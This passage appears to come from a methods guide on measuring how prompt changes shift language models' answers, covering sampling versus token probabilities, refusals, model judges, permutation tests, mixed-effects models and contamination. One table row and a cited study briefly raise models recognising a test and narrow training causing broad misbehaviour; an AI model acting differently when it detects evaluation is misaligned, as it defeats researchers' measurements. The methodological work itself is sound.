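| Reading token probabilities | The distribution of immediate answers | Access to probabilities, and short answers known in advance | Ignores reasoning and any answers not on the list |
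| Repeated sampling | The distribution of answers, including the effect of reasoning | Many completions | Misses rare answers |
| Asking the model | The model's estimate of a distribution, usually of people's answers | One completion | The estimate may not match what the model chooses |

**Reading token probabilities.** *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a survey question. The researcher obtains the model's probability for each answer option given the question, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. One run is enough because this method has no sampling noise.

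Rescaling can mislead if the options account for little of the total probability. If "A" has a probability of 0.02, "B" has 0.01, and openings such as "It depends" have the remaining 0.97, the rescaled split is 67 to 33, although the model would almost never choose either. The researcher should therefore report the options' combined probability before rescaling. Long options are also at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1.

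Reading the probabilities and sampling answers should agree when the options cover nearly everything and there is no reasoning trace. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (November 2026) found that they did in seven open models, which estimated the energy in different weights of food. For a typical prompt, the readable probabilities added up to between 94.3 and 100 per cent, depending on the model. The percentage rise in the estimates for each 1 per cent of extra weight differed between the two methods by less than 0.05 percentage points in every model.

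Hu and Levy showed in 2023 that asking a model about a text can give a different result from directly measuring the probabilities it assigns to words. To test whether a model knows English grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own probabilities perfectly would give the same result with both methods.

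In six models of that period, direct measurement usually did as well as asking the model or better, and the two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from simple next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answer does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. They read both results from token probabilities, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. Their warning applies to questions about language or about the model's own tendencies. If a researcher wants to know which gamble a model picks, the pick is the behaviour under study, and no measure is more direct.

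**Asking for the whole distribution.** In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to output A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. It output A in all 200 calls, much as the models in Foster's stated-probability task did. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one answer at a time, and 0.03 for each of the two prompts that asked for a description.

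The prompt contained the numbers and the model only had to reproduce them, so the contrast is less surprising. Jang and colleagues' survey test is more informative. They took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 people with different demographic profiles. The pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real distribution, compared with 0.22 for a single request to estimate the population's answers without personas.

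A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some tasks the logit of the most likely answer was 14 above that of the runner-up. A 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 17. The interface allowed at most 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1. This concentration of probability on one answer seems to come largely from instruction tuning. In OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage, the average distance from the target was 0.24 before this training and rose at each of three later stages, to 0.44.

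Jang and colleagues conclude that a draw from the response distribution "does not exist". This is too strong if it refers to the model's own distribution, because each of the 200 calls was a draw from that distribution, which put almost all its weight on A. The calls did not provide draws from the human distribution that the researcher hoped the model would imitate. Concentrated answers are a failure if the goal is to simulate a population, but they are the result when the model itself is being studied.

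The same distinction applies to *CogGym*, which compares models with people on published experiments. Its prompt for a stated distribution tells the model to estimate how a group of people would respond, not to answer as one participant. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median divergence from the human answers on text experiments was 0.11 with this prompt and 0.29 with ten sampled answers. Part of that gap is due to the small number of samples. Even if a model matched people perfectly, ten answers drawn from an even two-way split would miss the true share by 12 percentage points on average. *CogGym* also notes that the two methods measure different quantities.

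Whether stated or sampled distributions predict people better can depend on the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated distributions were usually better for general-purpose models, but that models trained on data from behavioural experiments tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

Repeated sampling is the standard for judging other ways of measuring how a model behaves. Token probabilities can replace it when the answers are short and immediate. A distribution stated by the model can't replace it, but is useful as a separate measurement, taken in its own conversation. If a model predicts that 60 per cent of people would accept a gamble but always accepts it itself, both results are worth reporting.

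### Forced choice and free text

A forced choice is easy to code, but it misses any answer that is not on the list. Free text shows how the model answers without a list, but the researcher then has to sort the answers. A good compromise is to collect a few hundred free-text answers first and build the options from them, plus "none of these".

The reply format can change the task. *CogGym* requires an answer followed by a brief explanation. Because a model generates text from left to right, an explanation that follows the answer cannot influence it. If the explanation came first, it would work as a short reasoning trace, and models that normally answer at once would in effect reason before answering. The order of the fields should therefore be the same in every condition.

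As in the album study, free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning, and the grouping can determine whether a shift appears. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. With one prompt, a model says "urgent review" with a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with a probability of 0.15. After a harmless rewording, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent response stays at 0.60, so counting the phrases separately would show a large shift where grouping them by meaning would show none.

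The right way to group answers depends on the claim being tested. In a study of tone, "immediate escalation" might count as more alarming than "urgent review", so merging them would hide the effect. The researcher should write the grouping rules before comparing the conditions, since it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that produces a shift.

Listing the acceptable answers in advance and measuring only those is also risky. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tried this on open questions with answers such as "umbrella", "sun hat" and "sunglasses", and the original model gave all the listed answers probabilities close to zero. The study instead generated 100 words per question and grouped them by meaning, which takes more work but doesn't require the researcher to know the answers in advance. However, it used top-k sampling, which removes the rarest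 words.

### Refusals and invalid replies

A refusal counts as an answer, and leaving refusals out can hide an effect, as the trolley example showed. Invalid replies need the same care, because a manipulation can change how often they occur. Suppose the control condition gives 50 yes and 50 no, while the treatment gives 50 yes, 30 no and 20 replies that the software can't read. Without the unreadable replies, the share of yes rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. With them, the rise could be anywhere from zero, if all 20 would have been no, to 20 points, if all would have been yes. Reporting this range shows readers how much the result depends on the unreadable replies. Asking again until the model gives a valid reply doesn't solve the problem, because it has the same effect as leaving the invalid ones out.

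It helps to record why a reply is unusable:

- **Refusal.** The model declines to answer. This is an outcome, and the researcher should compare its rate between conditions.
- **No clear choice.** The model answers "it depends" or picks two options. This is also an outcome, and often an interesting one.
- **Wrong format.** The choice is clear but the software can't read it. A person or a better program can recover it from the saved text.
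- **Cut off.** The reply reached the token limit. If the traces that lead to no are longer than those that lead to yes, a low limit removes more of the no answers. The remedy is to raise the limit and rerun both conditions.
- **Technical failure.** The provider returned an error and no text. The researcher can repeat the request, since the model didn't answer.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues kept invalid replies in a separate category, so the shares still described every completion. For any of this, the researcher needs to save the full text of each reply, along with the complete prompt, the exact model name, the date, all the settings, the number of tokens and the reason generation stopped.

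### Checking a model used as a judge

Reading thousands of free-text answers takes time, so researchers often have another language model, called a judge, sort them into categories. Researchers need to check the judge's labels against human ones. Two people should independently label a random sample of answers from every condition, without knowing which condition each answer came from. Their agreement shows how clear the categories are, and researchers can then compare the judge's labels with the ones the two people settle on.

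Simple agreement can be flattering when one category is rare. Suppose the coders find 10 refusals in 100 answers, the judge also finds 10, and only five are the same. They agree on 90 answers. But two coders who each labelled 10 answers as refusals at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

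A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the judge missed half the refusals, which the 90 per cent figure does not show. When refusals are this rare, the sample for human coding should include extra answers that the judge labelled as refusals, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

The judge's error rates also have to be similar in both conditions. Suppose the true refusal rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, and the judge detects 90 per cent of refusals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other answers. The measured rate will rise from 22 to 39 per cent, or 17 points instead of 20. But if the treatment is a polite persona that refuses so tactfully that the judge detects only 60 per cent of its refusals, the measured rate in that condition falls to 27 per cent, and the measured rise is only 5 points. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal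 this, so the researcher has to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each condition.

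## Choosing the number of samples and analysing the shift

Once every answer has a category or a score, the researcher has to summarise the difference between the conditions and estimate how much of it could be chance. The right summary depends on the type of answer, and the number of answers needed depends on the size of the shift and how widely the claim is meant to apply.

### Measures of shift

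In the running example, yes answers rise from 60 per cent in the baseline condition to 75 per cent in the treatment condition. Six common measures describe that shift as follows:

| Measure | Value here | Best for | Does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in proportions | 15 points | One answer of interest | Changes among the other answers |
| Odds ratio | 2 | Comparing shifts from different starting rates | How many answers changed |
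| Difference in means | 0.15, with yes as 1 and no as 0 | Ratings and counts | Changes in spread |
| Total variation distance | 0.15 | Several unordered answers | Direction |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.019 | Answers that appear or vanish | Direction |
| Change in entropy | From 0.97 to 0.81 bits | Claims about variety | Which answers became more common |

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share, is the proportion of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It ignores the order of a rating scale, so a move from 1 to 2 counts as much as a move from 1 to 7. A difference in means uses the order, but it is zero if every answer in one condition is 4 and the other condition has half 1s and half 7s.

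Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. If p_i and q_i are the shares of answer i in the two conditions, and m_i is their average, the divergence is:

JS = ½ × sum of p_i log2(p_i / m_i) + ½ × sum of q_i log2(q_i / m_i)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Two results from the album study, both at temperature 0.8, show how it differs from total variation distance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino found that *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell from 90 to 80 per cent of answers when the user was Spanish and rose from 90 to 100 per cent when the user was female. The total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases, but the divergence is 0.014 in the first and 0.052 in the second, where *Abbey Road* disappeared from the answers.

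Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H = −(sum of p_i log2 p_i)

If H is the entropy in bits, 2 to the power H is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. Entropy is suitable for testing whether a persona makes answers more diverse, but it can change little even when the most common answer is completely replaced. At temperature 1.3, mentioning a taste for Paul McCartney raised *Abbey Road* from 12 to 92 per cent of answers and reduced *The Dark Side of the Moon* from 88 per cent to zero. Entropy fell only from 0.53 to 0.40 bits, while the total variation distance was 0.88.

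### Why distances need a baseline

A difference in proportions is as likely to be too high as too low, so chance errors cancel out over many experiments. A distance can't be negative, so chance errors raise its average instead. Suppose a model chooses evenly among five options and the researcher collects 50 answers in each of two identical conditions. The difference in any one option's share has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.08. Its average absolute size is about 0.8 times that, or 0.064. Adding up this average for all five options and halving the total gives an average total variation distance of 0.16, although the true distance is zero.

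This bias shrinks as the samples grow, to about 0.04 with 1,000 answers per condition. It also depends on how the answers are distributed. With 50 answers per condition, it is about 0.05 when two options have shares of 90 and 10 per cent, and about 0.35 when twenty options are equally common. A distance of 0.2 could therefore be strong evidence of a shift in the first case, but sampling noise alone could produce it in the second.

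A permutation test finds the right baseline for the data at hand. Rauba and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Calculate the distance between the two conditions.
2. Put all the answers into one pool and split it at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between those groups.
4. Repeat the second and third steps B times, for example 999.
5. Count how many of the random distances are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

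Suppose the distance between the two sets of answers is 0.28, while 999 random shuffles of the answers give an average distance of 0.16, and 39 of them give a distance of at least 0.28. The p-value is (39 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.04. The researcher should report the baseline of 0.16 beside the 0.28, because a reader would otherwise attribute the whole distance to the change in input.

When Rauba and colleagues measured how personas changed answers to a medical question, distances around 0.2 were typical of personas with no detectable effect. A distance of 0.24 was significant for one combination of model and persona but not for others. They measured these distances between sets of similarity scores. To test significance, they shuffled the answers rather than the scores, because scores that involve the same answer are related.

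Entropy has the opposite bias, because a small sample tends to miss rare answers and so looks less varied than the distribution it came from. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the approximate size of the error as (r − 1) / (2n) nats, where r is the number of possible answers and n is the number of samples. For five options and 50 answers, the error is 0.04 nats, or about 0.06 bits. With 500 answers it is a tenth of that, so a condition can look more diverse just because it was sampled more. Equal sample sizes remove most of the problem if the two conditions have similar numbers of possible answers.

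### Separating the manipulation from any change of text

A permutation test rules out sampling noise, but a model may also respond to any change in the text, whatever its content. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer to 14.1 per cent. The first figure alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

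Yang and colleagues then re-examined a published study of how two Llama 3.1 models triage patients. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added expressions of uncertainty, or made the language more colourful. For each edit, they also generated a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the tokens. The matching matters because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. On one question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

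Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 shifted the answers by more than repeated sampling would explain, but only two of those 14 shifts exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Across several measures of change, only five of 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. The tests used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline. The results therefore don't rule out an effect of gender.

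Comparing the sizes of two changes can also hide a difference in direction. Suppose that swapping the patient's gender lowers the probability of a hospital referral by 3 points in every case, while paraphrasing moves it by 3 points up or down at random. Both changes have an average size of 3 points, but only the swap lowers the average probability. Yang and colleagues recommend using regression to estimate the signed shift when the hypothesis is about direction. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. However, the swap changed the model's final choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most of the log-odds were far from zero.

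### How many answers to collect

For a difference between two proportions, with n answers in each condition, the standard error is:

√[p1(1 − p1) / n + p2(1 − p2) / n]

If the rates are 60 and 75 per cent, with 100 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0024 + 0.001875) = 0.065. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, on each side, so an observed shift of 15 points is compatible with a true shift of 2 to 28 points. Halving this margin requires four times as many answers per condition. With 1,000 answers per condition, the margin is about 4 points and the interval runs from 11 to 19.

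A researcher who mainly wants to detect the shift can calculate the number that gives an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For a shift from 60 to 75 per cent, this comes to about 150 samples per condition. With 100, the chance of detecting the shift is only 63 per cent. A shift from 60 to 65 per cent would need almost 1,500 per condition, because halving the shift roughly quadruples the number required.

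The rates are unknown beforehand, so the researcher must guess them or run a pilot. A pilot with the same model and settings is better than figures from a human study, because the spread of a model's answers can be very different from that of people's. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino redrew samples of various sizes from 300 completions, the estimated shares stabilised with far fewer samples for answers concentrated on two albums than for answers spread over eleven.

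### When the effect depends on the wording

All these calculations apply to one fixed pair of prompts. Usually the researcher wants to know the average effect over many possible wordings, and the true effect may differ between them. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings, W the number of wordings, and n the number of answers per condition for each wording. The standard error of the average shift is then approximately:

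√{s² / W + [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (W × n)}

The first term comes from having tried only some of the wordings, and collecting more answers per wording doesn't reduce it. Suppose the rates average 60 and 75 per cent and the true effect varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. A budget of 1,000 answers per condition can then be spent in several ways:

| Wordings | Answers per wording, in each condition | Standard error |
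|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 25 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |

An analysis that ignores wording gives a standard error of 2.1 points in every row. With ten wordings, this is little more than half the true standard error. If the manipulation had no effect on average, such an analysis would still find a significant effect about 26 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. Collecting ten times as many answers for the same ten wordings, 10,000 per condition, would reduce the true standard error only from 3.8 to 3.2 points, while the standard error from the analysis that ignores wording would fall to 0.7.

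In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that grade texts. He uses a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in the scores that reflects real differences between the texts. One grade from one prompt and one model had a coefficient of 0.74. Five repeated grades raised it to 0.78, whereas four grades from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore generated the data himself, so these numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements of real models. In *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a fitted analysis in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

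The advantage of more wordings depends on s. If the true effect varied by only 2 points between wordings, ten wordings of 100 answers would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and adding more wordings would not be worth the effort. Repeats within a wording matter most when answers to the same prompt vary a lot. In the bottle experiment, Haase and colleagues attributed 33.70 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas to repeated sampling. A pilot with more than two or three wordings can show which situation applies.

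### Pseudoreplication and the unit of analysis

Treating repeated answers from one source as independent participants is called pseudoreplication. The answers may still be independent draws from one response distribution. Lin grants this for completions in fresh conversations, but points out that they all come from the same network with the same training. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, denies that repeated answers to a prompt are independent trials at all. The disagreement mostly disappears once it is clear whether the claim is about one prompt or about prompts in general. A thousand answers to the same prompt count as a thousand observations for the first kind of claim but only one for the second.

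The unit of analysis is whatever the researcher would have to sample again to test the claim afresh:

| Claim | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|
| This change to this prompt shifts this model's answers | Answer, each from a fresh conversation |
| The change shifts answers over the course of a conversation | Session |
| The manipulation shifts this model's answers however one words it | Wording |
| The manipulation shifts language models' answers in general | Model |

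If 20 sessions contain 40 questions each, a researcher making the second claim has 20 independent units, not 800, because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question.

The cost of clustering can be expressed as a design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variance due to differences between clusters. In the example with ten wordings, the variance of the true effect is 0.01 and the sampling variance of a single pair of answers is 0.4275, so ρ is 0.01 / 0.4375 = 0.023. Even with so small a ρ, 100 answers per wording give a design effect of 3.3, so the 1,000 answers per condition are equivalent to about 300 independent ones. With 40 wordings and 25 answers each, they are equivalent to about 650.

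Real studies can be much more clustered than this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave more broadly, uses groups of related prompts as its unit of analysis. For one of its measurements, treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes the correction easy by calculating clustered standard errors for tests of language models. It cites earlier work in which clustered errors were over three times as large as the usual ones.

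### A mixed-effects model and its alternatives

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of the manipulation and its variation across wordings together. For yes-or-no answers, with T equal to 0 in the baseline condition and 1 in the treatment condition, it can be written:

log-odds of yes for wording w = a + bT + u_w + v_w T

The parameter a is the average log-odds of a yes in the baseline condition, and b is the average effect of the manipulation. These are fixed effects, which are the same for every wording. The random effects, u_w and v_w, vary by wording: u_w is the difference between that wording's baseline log-odds and a, and v_w is the difference between the manipulation's effect with that wording and b. The software treats both as normally distributed and estimates their standard deviations. For ratings, the left side of the equation becomes the rating itself, and the right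 side gains a term for the noise in each answer.

In lme4, a common package for the statistical language R, the right side of the formula is:

condition + (1 + condition | wording)

The word "condition" inside the brackets produces v_w, and leaving it out is a serious mistake in this design. A model with only (1 | wording) lets wordings start from different rates but assumes that the manipulation has the same effect on all of them. In the example with ten wordings, its standard error would be close to the false 2.1 points. Lin's minimal code has this simpler form, with an intercept for each session and each item. He advises adding the extra term when the condition varies within them, as it does within wordings when every wording appears in both conditions.

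Wordings are random effects because the researcher has sampled a few of many possible wordings. Option order is a fixed effect because it has two values and the experiment uses both. Its interaction with the condition is also a fixed effect.

A much simpler analysis is often enough. The researcher calculates one shift per wording and treats those shifts as the data. Suppose ten wordings, with 100 answers per condition each, give shifts of 1, 33, 11, 23, −5, 18, 29, 7, 14 and 19 points. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 12, so the standard error is 12 / √10, or 3.8. With only ten values, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. Lin notes that this kind of averaging is mathematically equivalent to a multilevel model when each cluster has the same number of answers. Averaging also gives the result in percentage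 points, whereas the b of the logistic model is in log-odds and has to be converted.

The full model is more useful when the numbers of answers are unequal, when several things vary at once, such as wordings and scenarios, or when the variation itself is of interest. If only the average effect matters, another option is an ordinary regression with cluster-robust standard errors, which allow answers within a cluster to be related. Foster used these for his game, with the 12 variants as clusters. Lin warns that these standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 20 clusters and recommends corrected versions, but Foster's effects were so large that this could hardly have changed his conclusion.

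A cluster bootstrap redraws whole wordings with replacement, keeps all of each one's answers, recalculates the average shift, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. This works for measures whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the entropy difference, but it doesn't make up for a lack of clusters. For the ten shifts above, it would give an interval of about 7 points either way, which is too narrow, because with only ten values the interval should be 8.6 points either way. Lin therefore treats it as a check on another analysis.

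### Ten models and 107,083 words

The same kind of statistical model can separate what language models have in common from what distinguishes them. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, April 2026) did this with about 74.9 million ratings. Ten open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, rated 107,083 words on 14 scales that psychologists had used with people, including how positive, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale at temperature 1 and once more at temperature 0.

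For each scale they fitted the following equation to the repeated ratings:

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

Model j gives word i the rating y_ijk on repetition k, and μ is the overall average rating. The term τ_i is how far the models as a group rate that word above or below the average. The bias β_j is model j's tendency to rate all words high or low. The term ι_ij, which Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy, is the part of the rating specific to that model and that word, and ε_ijk is the noise between repetitions. Suppose the models' average rating for "thunder" is 6, and one model rates all words half a point higher than the others. Its expected rating for "thunder" is then 6.5. If it averages 8 over many repetitions, its idiosyncrasy for that word is 1.5.

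Averaged over the scales, idiosyncrasy (the interaction between model and word) accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance and the models' consensus for 32.1 per cent. Bias and noise made up the rest, about half. The idiosyncratic share ranged from 4.8 per cent for how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with men or women. Variation in a finite sample could produce a spurious interaction, so Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 data sets per scale with no interaction and fitted the same equation to them. The spurious interaction always accounted for less than 0.033 per cent of the variance.

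They also tested whether a model's idiosyncrasies were connected. They predicted its deviations on the fourteenth scale from its deviations on the other 13, and then from other models' deviations. The model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' deviations did. With the raw ratings, which include the consensus and the bias, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49.

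This is good evidence that the models differ in more than a general tendency to choose high or low numbers, but weaker evidence of a stable character. Each scale had essentially one set of instructions, so a model that interprets them unusually will rate many words unusually, and the equation counts this as idiosyncrasy. To separate this effect from a stable character, the researchers would need several versions of the instructions and a term for the interaction of model, word and wording. They leave open whether the differences persist in richer contexts and whether they predict behaviour.

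The study also found that the average of five ratings at temperature 1 correlated better with human ratings than a single deterministic rating at temperature 0, in all ten models and on all 14 scales. The average gain was 0.032, with overall correlations between 0.48 and 0.67. The gain is probably partly due to averaging, which keeps information about the model's less likely answers. If a model gives a word a 3 with a probability of 60 per cent and a 4 otherwise, temperature 0 always yields 3, while the average of many samples approaches 3.4. Because the comparison sets five answers against one, it shows the combined benefit of sampling and averaging. A single answer at temperature 0 also provides no estimate of ε, which the researcher needs to tell idiosyncrasy from noise.

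### From a few models to all models

Kriegmair and Wulff used over 100,000 words but only ten models. Their share of 16.9 per cent is very precise for those ten models, but another ten might give a noticeably different share.

Collecting more answers or trying more wordings doesn't show whether an effect holds in other models. If an effect appears in all six models tested, and the six are a random sample of all language models, the result is still compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with 39 per cent of models lacking the effect, since 0.61^6 is about 0.05. In practice, researchers choose models they have heard of or can afford. Milička adds that models are not independent of one another, because developers train them on similar text and sometimes on the output of older models. Six related models may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

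Estimates of how much models differ are also very imprecise when a study includes few models. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Lin suggests at least 20 models for stable estimates and would treat results from fewer than five as describing only those models. Didenko and colleagues report that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5 per cent of the time do so 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

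It is usually better to treat the models as fixed, which means including a separate effect for each model in the analysis and naming the models in the conclusion. Kishore shows that with four prompts and three models, the coefficient rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when the three models are the only ones of interest, because disagreement between them no longer counts as error. The higher figure is legitimate for the narrower claim about those three models. Testing one model well is enough to support a claim that some model shows an effect.

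### Deciding on the comparisons in advance

An experiment with three manipulations and four outcomes has 12 comparisons. If none of the manipulations has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent. Testing several wordings, temperatures or models multiplies the number of comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0042. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, the researcher needs about 75 per cent more answers, which in the running example means about 260 per condition instead of 150. When Rauba and colleagues compared eight personas in nine older models, 18 of the 72 distances were significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce three or four. Only two distances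 had p-values below 0.001, so at most those two would meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0007.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values of the m tests and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

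Lin recommends Holm's method for the few main comparisons in the preregistration. For a larger but limited set of exploratory tests, he suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If the exploration has no clear limits, no correction is possible, because nobody can count the tests. He would then report estimates with intervals, without claiming significance.

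A preregistration should also state when sampling will stop. Answers are so easy to collect that a researcher can check the result after every 100 and stop when it becomes significant. With ten such checks, an ineffective manipulation will appear to work about 19 per cent of the time. Lin instead proposes sampling until the interval is narrow enough, for example 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. This rule depends on the estimate's precision, not on whether it supports the hypothesis. For a claim about wordings in general, the interval must come from the clustered analysis, and reaching the target will take more wordings as well as more answers.

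Prompts need some trial and error before an experiment, which seems incompatible with a fixed plan. Lin therefore suggests registering in two stages, first the plan for developing and checking the questions, and then, once they are final, the plan for the experiment. If the plan proves flawed, the researcher can change it but should report the original analysis next to the new one.

### Standardised effect sizes

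Psychologists often divide a difference in means by the standard deviation of the answers. The result, Cohen's d, lets them compare studies that use different scales, and by convention 0.8 is a large effect. Cohen's d can be much larger for language models, because their answers to a fixed prompt often vary very little. In the bottle experiment, the creative persona's effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d of about 8.6, although originality rose by only three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

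Suppose a manipulation raises the average rating on a seven-point scale from 4.0 to 4.2 in both people and a model. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for people's answers and 0.1 for the model's, Cohen's d is 0.13 for people and 2 for the model. The model's d is larger because its answers vary less, not because it responds more to the manipulation. Lowering the temperature would usually raise d further without making the manipulation any stronger.

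Low variance distorts planning in the same way. By the standard formula for two means, detecting that difference takes about 880 people per condition, but only four answers from the model. Four may well be enough for that one prompt, but they can't show whether the shift would be 0.2 or zero with another wording, so Lin bases sample sizes on the number of independent units. Reports should give the raw shift first, in scale points or percentage points. If a standardised value is needed for comparison with a human study, dividing both shifts by the human standard deviation puts them on the same scale, and in this example gives 0.13 for each.

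## Judging whether a shift reveals something about the model

A shift can hold up under repeated sampling, new wordings and a sound analysis and still provide little evidence about the property a researcher wants to measure. In 2025, for example, Ben-Zion and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored in the high-anxiety range on a clinical questionnaire after reading about a car accident or an ambush, and in the low-anxiety range without the story. The rise could reflect a state that resembles anxiety, or the fact that people in such stories usually describe themselves as anxious.

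*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) lists the rival explanations that researchers must rule out before making a psychiatric claim about a machine. Most of them apply to any claim about an underlying property. The table adapts the ones that matter when a researcher changes a prompt, and adds the possibility that the model recognizes the test.

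| Rival explanation of the shift | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the items from training | New items give the same shift |
| The model continues the text as published accounts of people would | Other models, given the same materials, fail to predict the shift |
| The manipulation calls up a character | Telling the model to play that character, without the manipulation, does not produce the shift |
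| The model recognises a test or guesses its aim | The shift is the same in realistic materials that hide the aim |
| The answer format produces the shift | The shift remains with balanced options and with refusals counted |
| The scorer is biased | Human coders who don't know the condition find the same shift |
| The test measures something else in models | Its items go together as they do in people, and its scores agree with behaviour |

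### Contamination and theory-of-mind tests

Contamination, the presence of a test or something close to it in the training data, can mislead researchers in two ways. A model may have memorized the items and their answers, a problem researchers can address by writing new items. It may also have learned the published finding, for example that people prefer the certain option when a problem describes lives saved, and reproduce it even on new items.

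Theory-of-mind tests examine reasoning about other people's beliefs. In the classic false-belief story, a character puts an object in a box and leaves, and someone else moves it to a basket. A participant who follows the character's beliefs expects the character to look in the box. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s, so training text contains many of them.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models could solve tasks of this kind. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tasks that should have altered the answers. According to Lin, these changes included making an opaque container transparent and having someone trustworthy tell the character the truth. The models of that time often failed the altered versions. A model that had memorised the story would fail like this, but so would one that didn't realise people can see through a transparent container. Asking the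 model in a separate conversation whether the character can see the contents helps distinguish these two explanations.

An altered test may also no longer measure the same thing. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (*Is Machine Psychology here?*, 2024) examined 25 early studies. Nine had changed the original test to avoid contamination, but only one of those showed that the new version was still valid. New items may also be harder. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of the famous items and 70 per cent of the new ones, while people who have seen neither solve 90 and 85 per cent. Difficulty then accounts for about 5 points of the model's 25-point drop, and familiarity may account for the other 20.

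In February 2026, Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using stories written for a 2023 study instead of the classic ones. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions. The character was either present or absent when the object moved, and the last sentence described either what the character "thinks" or where the character looks. The researchers also varied which location came first in the story and which came last, and named each location twice, so a model could not succeed by repeating the location mentioned last or most often.

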